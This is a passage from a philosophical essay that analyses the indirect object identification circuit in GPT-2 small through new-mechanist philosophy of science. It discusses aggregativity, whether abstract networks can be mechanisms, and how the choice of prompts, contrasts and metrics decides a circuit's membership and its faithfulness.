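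"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests the proposed activity itself for several classes of heads. The test for copying calculates what each name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is much better evidence of copying than a drop in performance after ablation, which many other activities could also explain.

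They also investigated what the S-inhibition heads pass on. One possibility is a token signal, which would tell the name movers to avoid "John" wherever it occurs. Another is a position signal, which would tell them to avoid the place where the first "John" stands, whatever the name there. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences that preserved one signal and altered the other, and found that a simple sum fitted the results well:

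logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Each variable is 1 when its signal is intact and −1 when the signal points to the wrong name. The token variable is 0 when its signal concerns an unrelated name. The formula gives 3.30 with both signals intact and −3.30 with both reversed, and the measured values were 3.55 and −3.16. Reversing both signals therefore made the model prefer "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position signal matters more than twice as much as the token signal. It seems to come from the duplicate token and induction heads, since altering the position signal in their outputs had at least 88% of the effect of altering the S-inhibition heads' outputs.

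This use of induction heads was surprising because researchers knew them for continuing repeated patterns. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", induction heads make "Sally" more likely as the next word. Here, the same behaviour would favour "went" after the second "John", which does not help find "Mary". Instead, later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer. Machamer and colleagues define a function as the role an entity or activity plays in a mechanism. By this definition, induction heads can have different functions in the two cases even if their activity is the same.

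### The circuit in mechanist form

The new mechanists' categories fit the circuit well, but the description is incomplete under every one of them.

| Element | In the circuit | What the account leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | GPT-2 small prefers the name that occurs once over the name that occurs twice | What happens when both names occur twice |
| Entities | 26 attention heads, and the residual stream at the positions they read and change | What the MLPs and normalization steps contribute |
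| Activities | Detecting a repeated name, signalling its position, diverting attention from it, copying the other name | How the induction heads' output comes to indicate a position |
| Organization | The order of the layers, the positions where heads act, and which heads feed which | Why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" |
| Set-up conditions | The trained weights, and a sentence that fits one of the templates | How the first MLP prepares the names for the heads |
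| Termination conditions | "Mary" has a higher logit than "John" at the last position | Why two heads work against this result |

Machamer and colleagues avoid calling set-up conditions "inputs" because most of them are features of the mechanism itself. In their main example, the opening of a sodium channel, the set-up includes the arrangement of charges on the channel protein. The trained weights play a similar role in the indirect object identification circuit. They are in place before the model receives a sentence, and they determine what each head can do with it.

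Machamer and colleagues hold that every field stops at some level it treats as unproblematic. Molecular biologists, for example, seldom go below molecules and chemical bonds. Researchers who study this circuit can similarly stop at attending and copying without explaining softmax. Leaving out the MLPs is more serious because they operate at the same level as the heads. Ablating the first MLP made the model prefer "John". Ablating any one of the later MLPs did little, but ablating all of them together gave a difference of −1.1. Machamer and colleagues require a diagram of a mechanism to have an arrow for each activity, so a diagram of this circuit also needs arrows for what the MLPs do.

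The behaviour with two repeated names also shows that the account is incomplete. Wang and colleagues summarize the circuit as an algorithm: find the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice and the algorithm would remove both. As they had predicted, the model did worse, preferring the wrong name 23% of the time. But the algorithm does not explain why the model still preferred "Mary" the other 77% of the time. A control sentence that added another "John" instead produced only 0.4% errors.

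In 2022, this was the most detailed account of how a language model performs a natural task. Researchers now treat it with more caution, partly because they have found rival circuits for the same task. Some of the circuit's entities may also be the wrong ones if Bushnaq and colleagues are right that attending one token back can belong to components that span several heads. Their evidence, however, comes from a different model. The circuit is best seen as an early and influential hypothesis about a mechanism, with good evidence for some of its steps.

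### Aggregates and organized wholes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines organization as an arrangement in which parts interact to do something they could not do individually. It contrasts this with collections of parts that produce a result without being organized. A heart's pumping, for example, depends on how its parts are arranged, but its weight is the sum of their weights in any arrangement.

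Wimsatt (2022), in *Aggregativity*, an article that dates from 1997, makes the contrast more precise. A property of a whole is aggregative, or a mere sum, if it meets four conditions:

- It stays the same when parts change places, or when equivalent parts replace them.
- Adding or removing parts changes how much of the property there is, but not what kind of property it is.
- It stays the same when someone takes the system apart and puts it back together in another way.
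- The parts neither help nor hinder one another in contributing to it.

Wimsatt calls a property emergent if it is not aggregative. One can still explain such a property by the parts and how they are arranged, so emergence in this sense is not mysterious.

Two hypothetical pairs of attention heads, both of which raise the logit of the correct word, show how these conditions apply. The heads in the first pair act independently. The second is an induction pair, consisting of a previous token head and an induction head.

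| Heads left working | Independent pair | Induction pair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| The first only | 2 | 0 |
| The second only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 4 |

The independent pair meets all four conditions. If both heads are in the same layer, swapping them changes nothing. A third head that added 0.5 would bring the total to 3.5, no matter how we grouped the three. Neither head's contribution depends on the other's.

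The induction pair is different because each head depends on the other. In the phrase "Aunt Sally", the previous token head records at "Sally" that the preceding word was "Aunt". When "Aunt" comes up again, the induction head finds the position with that record and copies "Sally". It can't find that position without the record, and nothing else uses the record. The order matters too, because the previous token head must be in an earlier layer. Sawant and Krejčí report that induction heads appear abruptly during training, along with a sharp drop in the model's errors. One might expect this if neither head is much use without the other, though it does not prove that this is the reason.

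A simple calculation measures the departure from a sum:

interaction = both − first only − second only + neither

This gives 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the independent pair and 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4 for the induction pair. The effect of ablating a head is not always that head's share of the result. In the independent pair, ablating the heads one at a time lowers the result by 2 and 1, which add up to the total of 3. In the induction pair, ablating either head lowers the result by 4, so the two "shares" would add up to 8, twice what the pair produces.

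Transformers are aggregative in some respects and organized in others. Heads in the same layer don't affect each other's updates, and apart from the final normalization, the logit for "Mary" is the sum of the direct contributions from every head and MLP. But as Sawant and Krejčí point out, much of a transformer's power comes from composition, in which later heads use the results of earlier ones.

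The heads in this circuit compose in three ways. The previous token heads affect the induction heads' keys, which determine the positions the induction heads can match. The duplicate token and induction heads affect the S-inhibition heads' values, which determine what these heads copy. The S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend. None of these effects is a simple sum, because changing what a head attends to also changes what it copies. Softmax also makes the attention on each token depend on the others, because the proportions must add up to one, so more attention to "John" leaves less for "Mary".

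The name movers come closest to an aggregate, since all three add to the same logit. However, they are not strictly aggregative, because the backup heads respond when a researcher ablates the name movers. The formula for the position and token signals is also a sum, although the signals affect the output only through a chain of heads. It approximates the results of six experimental conditions, with an average error of 7% of the original difference. Wimsatt warns that approximations can make a system look more aggregative than it is, and someone who saw only this formula might not realize how organized the circuit is.

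Heads that add to the same logit also raise a problem for activities. In *Mechanisms* (2010), Persson argues that Machamer and colleagues' account has trouble when several causes contribute to one effect at once. Suppose a name mover adds 2 to the logit for "Mary" and a negative name mover subtracts 2. The logit stays the same, but activities are supposed to produce change. There is a fairly good reply in the case of a transformer. Each head computes its result before the sum, so a researcher can measure the 2 and the −2 separately. Each head has therefore produced something, even though their effects cancel.

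### From roles to organization

Hu and colleagues argue that one can know the role of every component without knowing how the components are organized. They illustrate this with an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain were active in a way that predicted the movement. Each side might have sustained this activity by itself, both might have held redundant copies, or each might have depended on the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. The two sides were therefore partly redundant but connected, and either could maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

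The duplicate token heads and induction heads both indicate where the first "John" is, but Wang and colleagues' ablation results suggest that they don't supply independent shares of the signal. With only the circuit running, the difference between the logits was about 3. It fell to 0.60 without the duplicate token heads and to 0.97 without the induction heads. These losses add up to well over 4, but ablating the S-inhibition heads, which both groups act through, reduced the difference by less than 3, to 0.24. The two groups therefore seem to depend on each other, as the members of the induction pair do.

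Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affected the induction heads' queries and found no significant effect. This is evidence against the duplicate token heads feeding the induction heads, which they could do by changing those queries, since both act at the same position. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that three of the seven heads amplify a position signal that the other four supply. These three seem to work mainly through the S-inhibition heads' keys, which affect how much attention the S-inhibition heads pay to the second "John". Ablating either group would then weaken the same signal.

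Hu and colleagues recommend disturbing particular paths and measuring the intermediate quantities that should change, as well as the final output. Wang and colleagues did this when they patched the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", as the proposed organization predicts. To test the amplification hypothesis in a similar way, one could patch the three heads' effect on the S-inhibition heads' keys and check whether attention to the second "John" falls while the position signal written there stays the same.

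## Whether a network defined by mathematics can be a mechanism

Rabiza expects some mechanists to deny that deep neural networks are genuine mechanisms, on the grounds that their parts do not actually do anything. Attention heads are described with verbs such as "copy" and "amplify", but a head is a set of matrices and equations, and its results would follow by arithmetic even if nobody had ever built a computer. A ventricle, by contrast, has to contract to move blood, and it can fail to do so.

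### The abstractness objection

The objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Mechanisms are concrete, and their parts cause changes in one another.
2. A neural network consists of matrices and functions, which are mathematical objects.
3. The same network can run on different hardware, so no physical parts belong to it.
4. Mathematical necessities are not mechanisms.
5. Therefore a circuit, which is part of a network, is not a mechanism.

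Interpretability researchers sometimes accept the second premise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call networks mathematical objects, "inherently abstract rather than physical systems", but also want causal explanations of them. They point out that researchers study networks by experiment and rarely by proof. This doesn't answer the objection, because people also use computers to check whether large numbers are prime, and those numbers are still abstract.

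The fourth premise comes from the mechanists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists mathematical necessities among the things that are not mechanisms, because they hold in every possible world and so do not depend on what causes what in this one. It also lists objects that aren't doing anything.

### The running computation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes abstract computation, which mathematicians study mostly without considering machines, from concrete computation, which happens in physical systems such as computers and brains. The name "GPT-2 small" is similarly ambiguous. It can refer to a mathematical function, a file of weights on a disk, or what happens in a computer when someone runs the model.

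The mathematical function is abstract, as the second premise requires. The file that stores the model is concrete but idle. Activities occur only while the model runs, when the processor reads stored numbers and writes new ones, and the activations in one layer cause those in the next. This fits the Encyclopedia's remark that mechanisms involving machines are machines in action.

Hardware faults help show that these are causal relations. If a fault changes one stored digit in layer 7, the activations in layer 9 may come out wrong. Arithmetic cannot malfunction, so the fault must be in a physical process. Activation patching makes the same kind of change on purpose. Wang and colleagues shifted the name movers' attention by feeding those heads different numbers.

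A critic could reply that someone could in principle have derived the shift by hand. That is true, but the derivation only gives the result that a computer will reach if it computes the function correctly, and how the computer's parts affect one another determines whether it does. The fourth premise is therefore true of the function but irrelevant to what happens when a particular computer runs it.

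### Components that can be made of anything

If the mechanism is a run on a particular computer, the third premise becomes more of a problem. Researchers who found a circuit on their own machine might seem to have explained only that machine. The heads are also hard to find in the hardware. Rabiza notes that, except on some specialized chips, computers usually simulate networks through matrix operations, without a separate physical unit for each node. The same arithmetic units may compute one head and then another.

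The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's account of computing systems as mechanisms allows a network defined by mathematics to be a mechanism. *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms* (Fuentes, 2024) describes the account as requiring a computing system to process medium-independent vehicles according to a rule. The vehicles are whatever the system operates on, such as strings of digits. They are medium-independent if they can be made of any material with enough distinguishable states that the system can change in the right ways.

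Fuentes illustrates this with a mousetrap and a device that raises one number to the power of another. A mousetrap can use springs or a laser and a falling cage, but it always has to act on a mouse. The calculating device and the things it operates on can both be made of many materials. Transformers resemble the calculating device. In an ordinary computer, each digit of an activation is, as Rabiza says, a range of voltages, and any voltage within the range counts as the same digit.

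On this account, the third premise conflates two claims. A network doesn't need any particular material, but every run of it has physical parts. Piccinini also holds that computation doesn't require representation, so one can accept that a running network is a computing mechanism before deciding whether its features represent anything.

Two machines made of different materials can then share what Fuentes calls a higher-order mechanism, even though their physical mechanisms differ. Fuentes discusses a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. One logic gate produces the sum digit and another the carry, so 1 and 1 give a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1. This arrangement of gates is the higher-order mechanism, and engineers can build it from transistors or vacuum tubes. Someone who has either wiring diagram can work out the gates, but nobody can tell from the gates alone which hardware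 the machine uses.

Describing a higher-order mechanism requires a set of basic components shared by explanations of that kind of system. Logic gates are one such set for digital computers, but Fuentes allows others, such as the cells of a grid whose states change by fixed rules. Under this account, attention heads can therefore be components whatever hardware the network runs on, but the account doesn't show that they are better candidates than neurons or weight components.

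Critics have attacked medium independence as a definition of computation. *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (Maley, 2023) argues that the definition either counts too many things as computing or excludes natural cases such as brains. Fuentes reports one of Maley's examples, a cylinder lock, which responds only to the shape of the key. This is a bigger problem for a general theory of computation than for the reply given here, since nobody doubts that a computer running GPT-2 computes.

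Rabiza also makes two weaker arguments. One uses Piccinini's remark that even an unbuilt Turing machine has components, a tape and a device that moves along it, whose organized activities explain its computations. But an unbuilt machine doesn't do anything, so its definition seems to describe only a possible mechanism. Rabiza compares such systems to geometric triangles, and geometric triangles have no physical effects either.

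The other argument is that networks are teleofunctional mechanisms, meaning mechanisms that have a purpose, which here is to compute. Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, finds a tension in this idea, because purposes depend on the physical properties of whatever carries out the computation, while computations do not. The reply doesn't need this argument, because the minimal definition of a mechanism doesn't require a function.

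### How much detail a mechanism needs

Even if a running network is a mechanism, a description of its circuits may leave out too much to explain the network. A diagram of attention heads, for example, omits every transistor. Rabiza cites Craver's completeness norm, under which an explanation must include all the causally relevant parts and operations, with no gaps or placeholders.

In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, Piccinini and Craver (2011) regard a functional analysis, which explains a capacity by dividing it into simpler capacities, as a mechanism sketch. A sketch omits some of the mechanism's structure, and adding the missing structure turns it into a full mechanistic explanation. Rabiza treats explanations of neural networks as such sketches and considers them sufficient for most explainable AI.

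According to Fuentes, the philosopher Haimovici presented a dilemma for mechanistic accounts of computation. An explanation that leaves out physical detail remains a sketch, but adding that detail means it no longer covers other hardware. For example, an account of the indirect object identification circuit that included one chip's transistors would not apply to the same model on another chip.

Whether a mechanistic explanation of a circuit can leave out the hardware depends on why mechanists allow omissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* report that Craver denies that more details are always better. He acknowledges that ideally complete explanations would often be unwieldy, and that scientists leave things out for legitimate practical reasons. But if those were the only reasons, the ideal explanation of the circuit would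 still include the transistors.

Boone and Piccinini give a stronger reason in *Mechanistic Abstraction*. They argue that even an ideally complete explanation leaves details out, because identifying the components and causal powers that produce a general phenomenon requires some abstraction. The preference for "Mary" over "John" is a general phenomenon, since it occurs on any computer that runs GPT-2 small properly. An explanation of why it occurs on all of them should describe what they share.

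Fuentes also reports Coelho Mollo's objection that requiring enough distinguishable states is too weak a constraint to make an explanation mechanistic. One response is that a circuit diagram does more than meet this requirement. Fuentes points out that a functional analysis may divide an activity into steps that the whole system performs, as when one cook carries out every step of a recipe. A mechanistic explanation assigns the steps to different parts, as Wang and colleagues did when they assigned copying to the name movers and diverting attention to the S-inhibition heads.

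Their account is still a sketch, because it does not explain what the MLPs contribute. But this gap is in the description of the computation, and more information about the hardware would not fill it.

### Organization without fixed places or times

Mechanists usually describe organization in space and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives location, size, shape, position and orientation as examples of spatial organization, and order, rate and duration as examples of temporal organization. Only some of these have a counterpart in a transformer.

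Layers and token positions determine which results a head can use, as a heart's layout determines which chamber receives the blood. They serve many of the purposes of physical location, but they are not places on a chip. A computer can store the vectors for "Mary" and "John" far apart or side by side without affecting the prediction, as long as each head reads the right ones. Mechanists can accept this, since the Encyclopedia says they sometimes have to give up the assumption of localization.

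Order is more complicated because the same network can be computed in different orders. One program could run GPT-2 small on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by computing layer 0 for every word, then layer 1, and so on. Another program with the same weights could take "When" through all 12 layers before starting on "Mary". Both orders are valid because each position in GPT-2 draws only on itself and earlier positions.

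In the first program, the duplicate token heads in layer 0 act at the second "John" before the previous token heads in layers 2 and 4 act at "went". In the second program, the previous token heads act first, because "went" comes earlier in the sentence. Both programs run the previous token heads at "went" before the induction heads at the second "John", because the induction heads use their output. The programs' shared organization is therefore an order of dependence, which only partly determines the order in time.

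The programs can also differ inside a single head. Take again the head whose scores for "Mary", "John" and "store" are 3, 1 and 0, and suppose the words would add 2, −2 and 0 to the logit for "Mary" if the head gave them its full attention. The first program converts the scores into proportions (0.84, 0.11 and 0.04) and uses them to mix the three values, which gives 1.46. The second program avoids computing the proportions. It takes the exponential of each score as a weight, keeps two running totals, and divides one by the other at the end:

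| Words included so far | Total of weight × value | Total of weights |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 40.17 | 20.09 |
| "Mary", "John" | 34.73 | 22.80 |
| "Mary", "John", "store" | 34.73 | 23.80 |

The result is 34.73 / 23.80, which is again 1.46. But the second program never stores the number 0.84, so it is less obvious what it means for the head to give "Mary" 0.84 of its attention. The ejection fraction in cardiology is a similar quantity. It is the share of the blood in a full ventricle that leaves with each beat. No part of the heart contains this number, but it is a real relation between two volumes. In the second program, the attention on "Mary" is likewise a relation between the name's weight, 20.09, and the total, 23.80.

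Whether the two programs have the same mechanism depends on the choice of basic components. If the components are attention heads, the mechanism is the same, because both programs have the same heads performing the same activities with the same dependencies. If the components are single arithmetic operations, the mechanisms differ, because the first program divides once for each word and the second divides only once. Heads are the more useful choice for explaining the preference for "Mary", since both programs produce it.

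The network's equations don't include rate or duration. A heart beating at a tenth of its normal rate would fail, but a model running at a tenth of its normal speed would still predict "Mary". Fuentes gives a more extreme example from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change state by simple rules. A player can build a copy of the game inside the game, with each block of 2,048 by 2,048 cells acting as one cell of the copy. The copy follows the same rules, but each of its steps takes 35,328 steps of the original.

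### What this changes for interpretability

In practice, this mainly means that hardware belongs in some explanations and not in others. Rabiza makes an exception for cases where the physical medium affects performance, such as a language model running on a smartphone or image recognition on inadequate hardware in a self-driving car. If the phenomenon is that the car recognizes a pedestrian in time, the processor's speed is part of the explanation.

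Rounding can also affect a network's output. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of each result. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but programs that add in different orders can still produce slightly different activations from the same weights and text. When two words have almost equal scores, this may decide which one scores higher. Rabiza acknowledges that mechanistic explanations of abstractly specified models typically miss such effects of hardware and compilation. These effects are unlikely to matter for GPT-2 small's average score advantage for the correct name, because that advantage is large.

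For most other purposes, researchers can keep ablating and patching as before, and they can describe the results as causes and effects if they are referring to the running model. But such causation is not enough to show that training has produced a mechanism for a particular behaviour, because earlier activations also cause later ones in a GPT-2 with random weights. Researchers still have to identify the behaviour and find the parts responsible for it.

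## The phenomenon: what a circuit is a circuit for

Glennan's law, as mechanists sometimes call it, holds that every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, so nobody can draw a mechanism's boundary without saying what the mechanism does. For example, the heart's pumping and its thumping noise have different mechanisms because they are different phenomena. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the biologist Stuart Kauffman first stated the principle in 1971.

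In GPT-2 small, for example, the S-inhibition heads divert attention from a repeated name. They belong to the mechanism if the phenomenon is that the model assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John". If the phenomenon is instead that the model predicts a name rather than a word such as "the", they may not belong to it, because diverting attention from one name to another should make little difference to whether the model predicts a name.

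### What a description of a phenomenon includes

Describing a phenomenon only as an input and an output leaves out too much, according to Machamer and colleagues. For a language model, such a description might be a sentence about Mary and John and the prediction "Mary". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a mechanism often has many inputs and outputs, and some central features of a phenomenon are neither, because they concern how it unfolds over time. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* lists what a full description should cover, using the example of the action potential, the brief electrical pulse with which a neuron signals. The table applies the list to the action potential and to GPT-2 small's preference for the name that occurs once.

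| What to describe | Action potential | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitating conditions, which set it off | A large enough change in voltage at the cell body | A sentence that names two people and repeats one of them |
| Manifestations | How fast the voltage rises, how high it goes, how long the neuron takes to recover | An average difference of 3.56 between the two names' logits |
| Inhibiting conditions, which prevent it | A poison that blocks sodium channels | Ablating the first MLP |
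| Modulating conditions, which alter it | The neuron's diameter, the density of its channels | An earlier sentence that repeats the other name |
| Non-standard conditions | Laboratory equipment that holds the voltage fixed | Ablating the name movers, after which backup heads take over |
| Byproducts | A slight movement of charge as a channel opens | Changes in the scores of words other than the two names |

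Biologists have used the byproduct in the table, a slight movement of charge, to choose between accounts of the sodium channel, even though it apparently does nothing for the neuron's signalling. On the textbook account, part of the channel is a helix with positive charges spaced along it. Rotating the helix moves exactly as much charge as biologists measure, and a rival account has to predict the same amount.

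Craver asks for this much detail because two proposed mechanisms can imply the same behavior in normal cases but different behavior in others. For example, Wang and colleagues' algorithm fits ordinary sentences, but its limits appeared under a modulating condition, when both names occurred twice.

### Lumping and splitting

Researchers can also misjudge how many phenomena they are studying. Craver calls treating several phenomena as one a lumping error, and treating one phenomenon as several a splitting error.

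Memory is the standard example of a lumping error. Psychologists once grouped many abilities together as memory. Then they studied patients such as Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events after surgeons removed part of both temporal lobes, but who could still learn new skills. Craver, in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (2004), sets out the argument that many neuroscientists drew from such cases:

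1. Memory for facts and memory for skills can fail independently.
2. If two phenomena can fail independently, they have different mechanisms.
3. A genuine kind of phenomenon has only one mechanism.
4. Therefore memory for facts and memory for skills are different kinds.

Craver accepts that this pattern of reasoning is common but explores its limits. The heart suggests why the reasoning needs limits. A disease can weaken the left ventricle and spare the right, but cardiologists still treat pumping as a single phenomenon to explain circulation. They divide it in two when they want to explain why fluid collects in the lungs.

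Comparing mechanisms doesn't always settle how to divide phenomena. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, argue that how we compare mechanisms and how we divide phenomena depend on each other. Psychologists measure response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action, with several tasks. In one, people press a key when they see a face unless a stop signal appears. In another, they respond with the left hand to something on the right. The second may measure the same ability, or it may measure how people select a response.

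Any two brain processes differ in some details, so to check whether both tasks engage the same mechanism in the brain, scientists have to decide which details matter and which parts are only background. That decision requires a view of what the ability is, which was the original question. Francken and colleagues do not think this circularity is insurmountable. They expect scientists to alternate between revising their list of abilities and revising their accounts of mechanisms, and to judge the whole set of concepts by how well it works.

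Circuit researchers are in the same position. "Indirect object identification" is the name of a task, and whether everything a model does on that task is one phenomenon is an open question.

### Prompts, contrasts and metrics

Researchers specify the phenomenon by choosing a set of prompts on which the model shows the behaviour, a set of contrast prompts that supply the replacement activations, and a metric that scores the output. For path patching, Wang and colleagues used sentences from their 15 templates, the same sentences with the names replaced by three unrelated ones, and the difference between the logits of the two names in the original sentence.

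The contrast matters because patching can only detect components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Wang and colleagues' results for the S-inhibition heads show how much difference this can make. These heads signal which position and which name to avoid, and the formula for the two signals was:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Suppose a researcher runs the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and replaces the outputs of all the S-inhibition heads with their outputs on a contrast sentence. The formula predicts the following:

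| Contrast sentence | Position | Token | Logit difference | Fall from 3.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When Sarah and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" | 1 | 0 | 2.31 | 0.99 |
| "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | −1 | 1 | −1.32 | 4.62 |
| "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | −1 | −1 | −3.30 | 6.60 |

In the first contrast sentence, the repeated name is again the second of the pair, so the heads still point to the right position and lose only the information that the name to avoid is "John". In the last sentence, they point to Mary's position and to her name, and the model switches to "John".

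If the researcher keeps only the groups of heads whose replacement lowers the difference by more than 1, the S-inhibition heads are in the circuit under two of the contrasts and out of it under the other. The name movers should stay in the circuit even under the contrast with Sarah and Tom, because their replaced outputs would support "Sarah" instead of "Mary". This contrast mostly helps explain why the model predicts "Mary" and not another name that could have been in that place. The contrast in which Mary gives the drink helps explain why the model predicts the person mentioned once. These are different phenomena, so it is unsurprising that different heads matter to them.

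The choice of metric also affects which heads seem relevant. A head might add 2 to the logit of every name whenever a name is likely to come next. Ablating it would lower the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, so the head would seem irrelevant if the metric were the difference between them. If the metric were the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "the", ablating the head would lower it by 2.

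Even the choice of ablation can amount to a choice of contrast. Suppose a head's output has a strength of 5 on one sentence and 3 on another. Replacing the output with the average, 4, changes it by only 1 in each case and largely preserves what the head does on both sentences. Replacing it with zero removes this shared part too. Ablating with averages therefore tests how the model tells the sentences in the set apart, while ablating with zeros also tests what it does on all of them.

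Hu and colleagues treat such choices as part of the evidence for any claim about a mechanism. They also advise researchers to specify the phenomenon precisely enough to determine what kind of organization an explanation must capture.

### Circuits that work on average

A faithfulness score depends on the same choices. In 2024, Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the network can greatly change how faithful a circuit appears. They concluded that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. The 87% faithfulness that Wang and colleagues reported for the indirect object identification circuit therefore applies to the particular way they ran the test.

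*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect when it compared two ways of testing circuits for a copying task in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. If a circuit includes a connection from one head to another, the stricter test sends the first head's new output only to the second head. The more lenient and more common test sends it to every later component that could read it. The lenient test, which therefore includes connections that the discovery method had thrown out, made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate.

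Bayat Makou and colleagues, citing Miller and colleagues, also note that an average can hide failures on particular inputs. Suppose the full model gives a logit difference of 4 on each of two sentences, and the circuit gives 7 on one and 1 on the other. Both average 4, but the circuit is off by 3 on each sentence.

This happens with real circuits. Also in 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three published circuits by looking for the inputs on which each differed most from the full model. The indirect object identification circuit failed badly on some ordinary sentences from its task. The circuit may be missing some parts, or the task may combine several phenomena, only some of which the circuit explains.

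Later evidence supports the second possibility. In 2026, Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the indirect object identification task. They followed the flow of information through attention heads in a single run of the model, without patching. The circuits clustered into families, which suggests that the model handles some kinds of sentence differently from others. If so, an average over all the templates would describe a mixture and might not match how the model handles any one kind of sentence, just as an average of the pulses from two kinds of neuron might match neither kind.

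However, a difference between circuits does not alone justify splitting a phenomenon. When Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words in a copying task were, they extracted different-looking circuits but found no reliable evidence of different computations. Treating the copying of rare words and the copying of common words as separate phenomena would have been a mistake.

They also tested their methods on a task with two real phenomena in it. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. After one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word in the prompt and copy what came after it. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and give an answer it had memorized. In six of the trained models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The circuits extracted for the two rules also differed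 in structure and function. Describing the phenomenon as "answering the question" would have lumped two phenomena together. A similar check for the families that Franco and colleagues found would be to run each family's circuit on the other families' prompts and see whether it still works.

### Heads that serve several tasks

Researchers usually name a circuit after the task on which they found it, which can make its attention heads seem more specialized than they are. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues found that the indirect object identification circuit also exists in a larger version of GPT-2, and that the model reuses most of it for another task. In that task, the model reads a list of objects and their colours, then must name the colour of one. About 78% of the heads in the two circuits were the same.

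The two circuits differed mainly in how the model ruled out the wrong answers. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four middle-layer heads so that the colour circuit behaved more like the name circuit, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This improvement is stronger evidence of a shared process than the overlap alone, because two tasks could use the same heads in unrelated ways.

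The mechanist account allows different mechanisms to share parts, as the heart's valves are involved in both pumping and thumping. But a name mover head that also copies colour words is not specifically for names. "Copying a name to the last position" describes the head's role in one mechanism, while its activity is more general.

The result also raises the possibility of a splitting error. If the model handles names and colours in much the same way, the phenomenon may be better described as picking an item from a list after ruling out the others. Researchers have since found shared components in other sets of related tasks, and substantial overlap among the steps of some reasoning tasks. Looking for one circuit per task led them to count too few mechanisms in some places and may also have led them to count too many in others.

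### Whether circuits depend on the investigator

The researcher chooses the prompts, the contrast and the metric, and these choices affect which heads are in the circuit. One might conclude that the circuit partly reflects the researcher's interests, not just facts about the network. Williams and colleagues' view that the best decomposition depends on one's purpose lends some support to this conclusion. A critic could add that a heart pumps blood whether or not anyone studies it, while a language model does so many things that almost any behaviour could become a phenomenon if someone wrote prompts for it.

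Craver answers that context determines which question is being asked, but not its answer. Whether a piece of information is relevant to the phenomenon is "as much an objective fact about the world as any other". On this view, people's interests determine which phenomena they study, but the world's causal structure determines which parts are relevant to those phenomena. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this combination as something like the default view among mechanists.

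This reply works well for the S-inhibition heads. A researcher who uses Sarah and Tom as the contrast will find that replacing these heads' outputs has a small effect, while another who has Mary give the drink will find a large one. They do not disagree, because each can repeat the other's experiment and get the same result, whatever either of them wants to find.

The choice of phenomenon isn't arbitrary. Researchers can be wrong about whether the phenomenon exists, and they may find that they have described it badly. Scientists sometimes change their account of what they are explaining as they learn how it works, which Bechtel and Richardson call "reconstituting the phenomenon". Redescribing the name task and the colour task as one ability would be an example.

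But relevance is objective only once the phenomenon is specified, and many claims about circuits do not specify it. "The circuit for indirect object identification" leaves out the contrast and the metric, so two researchers could report different heads without being able to tell whether they disagree. The fall of 0.99 is a fact about the model, but the researcher also chooses the cut-off for how large a fall counts. The reply therefore supports a claim such as "replacing these heads' outputs with those from this contrast lowers this metric by 0.99" better than it supports a list of the circuit's members.

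### Why behaviour comes into it

If the phenomenon determines what belongs to a mechanism, researchers need to know the phenomenon well, which requires studying the model's behaviour as well as its internals. Williams and colleagues call it misleading at best to present mechanistic interpretability as an alternative to studying behaviour, as researchers often do. They point out that interpretability researchers already rely on behaviour whenever they ablate part of a model and watch the output. They recommend further experiments that map a model's unexpected behaviour in unusual cases, record how it breaks down, and look for patterns of error that would distinguish one algorithm from another. Such experiments can reveal new phenomena to explain and rule out some explanations before anyone examines the model's internals.

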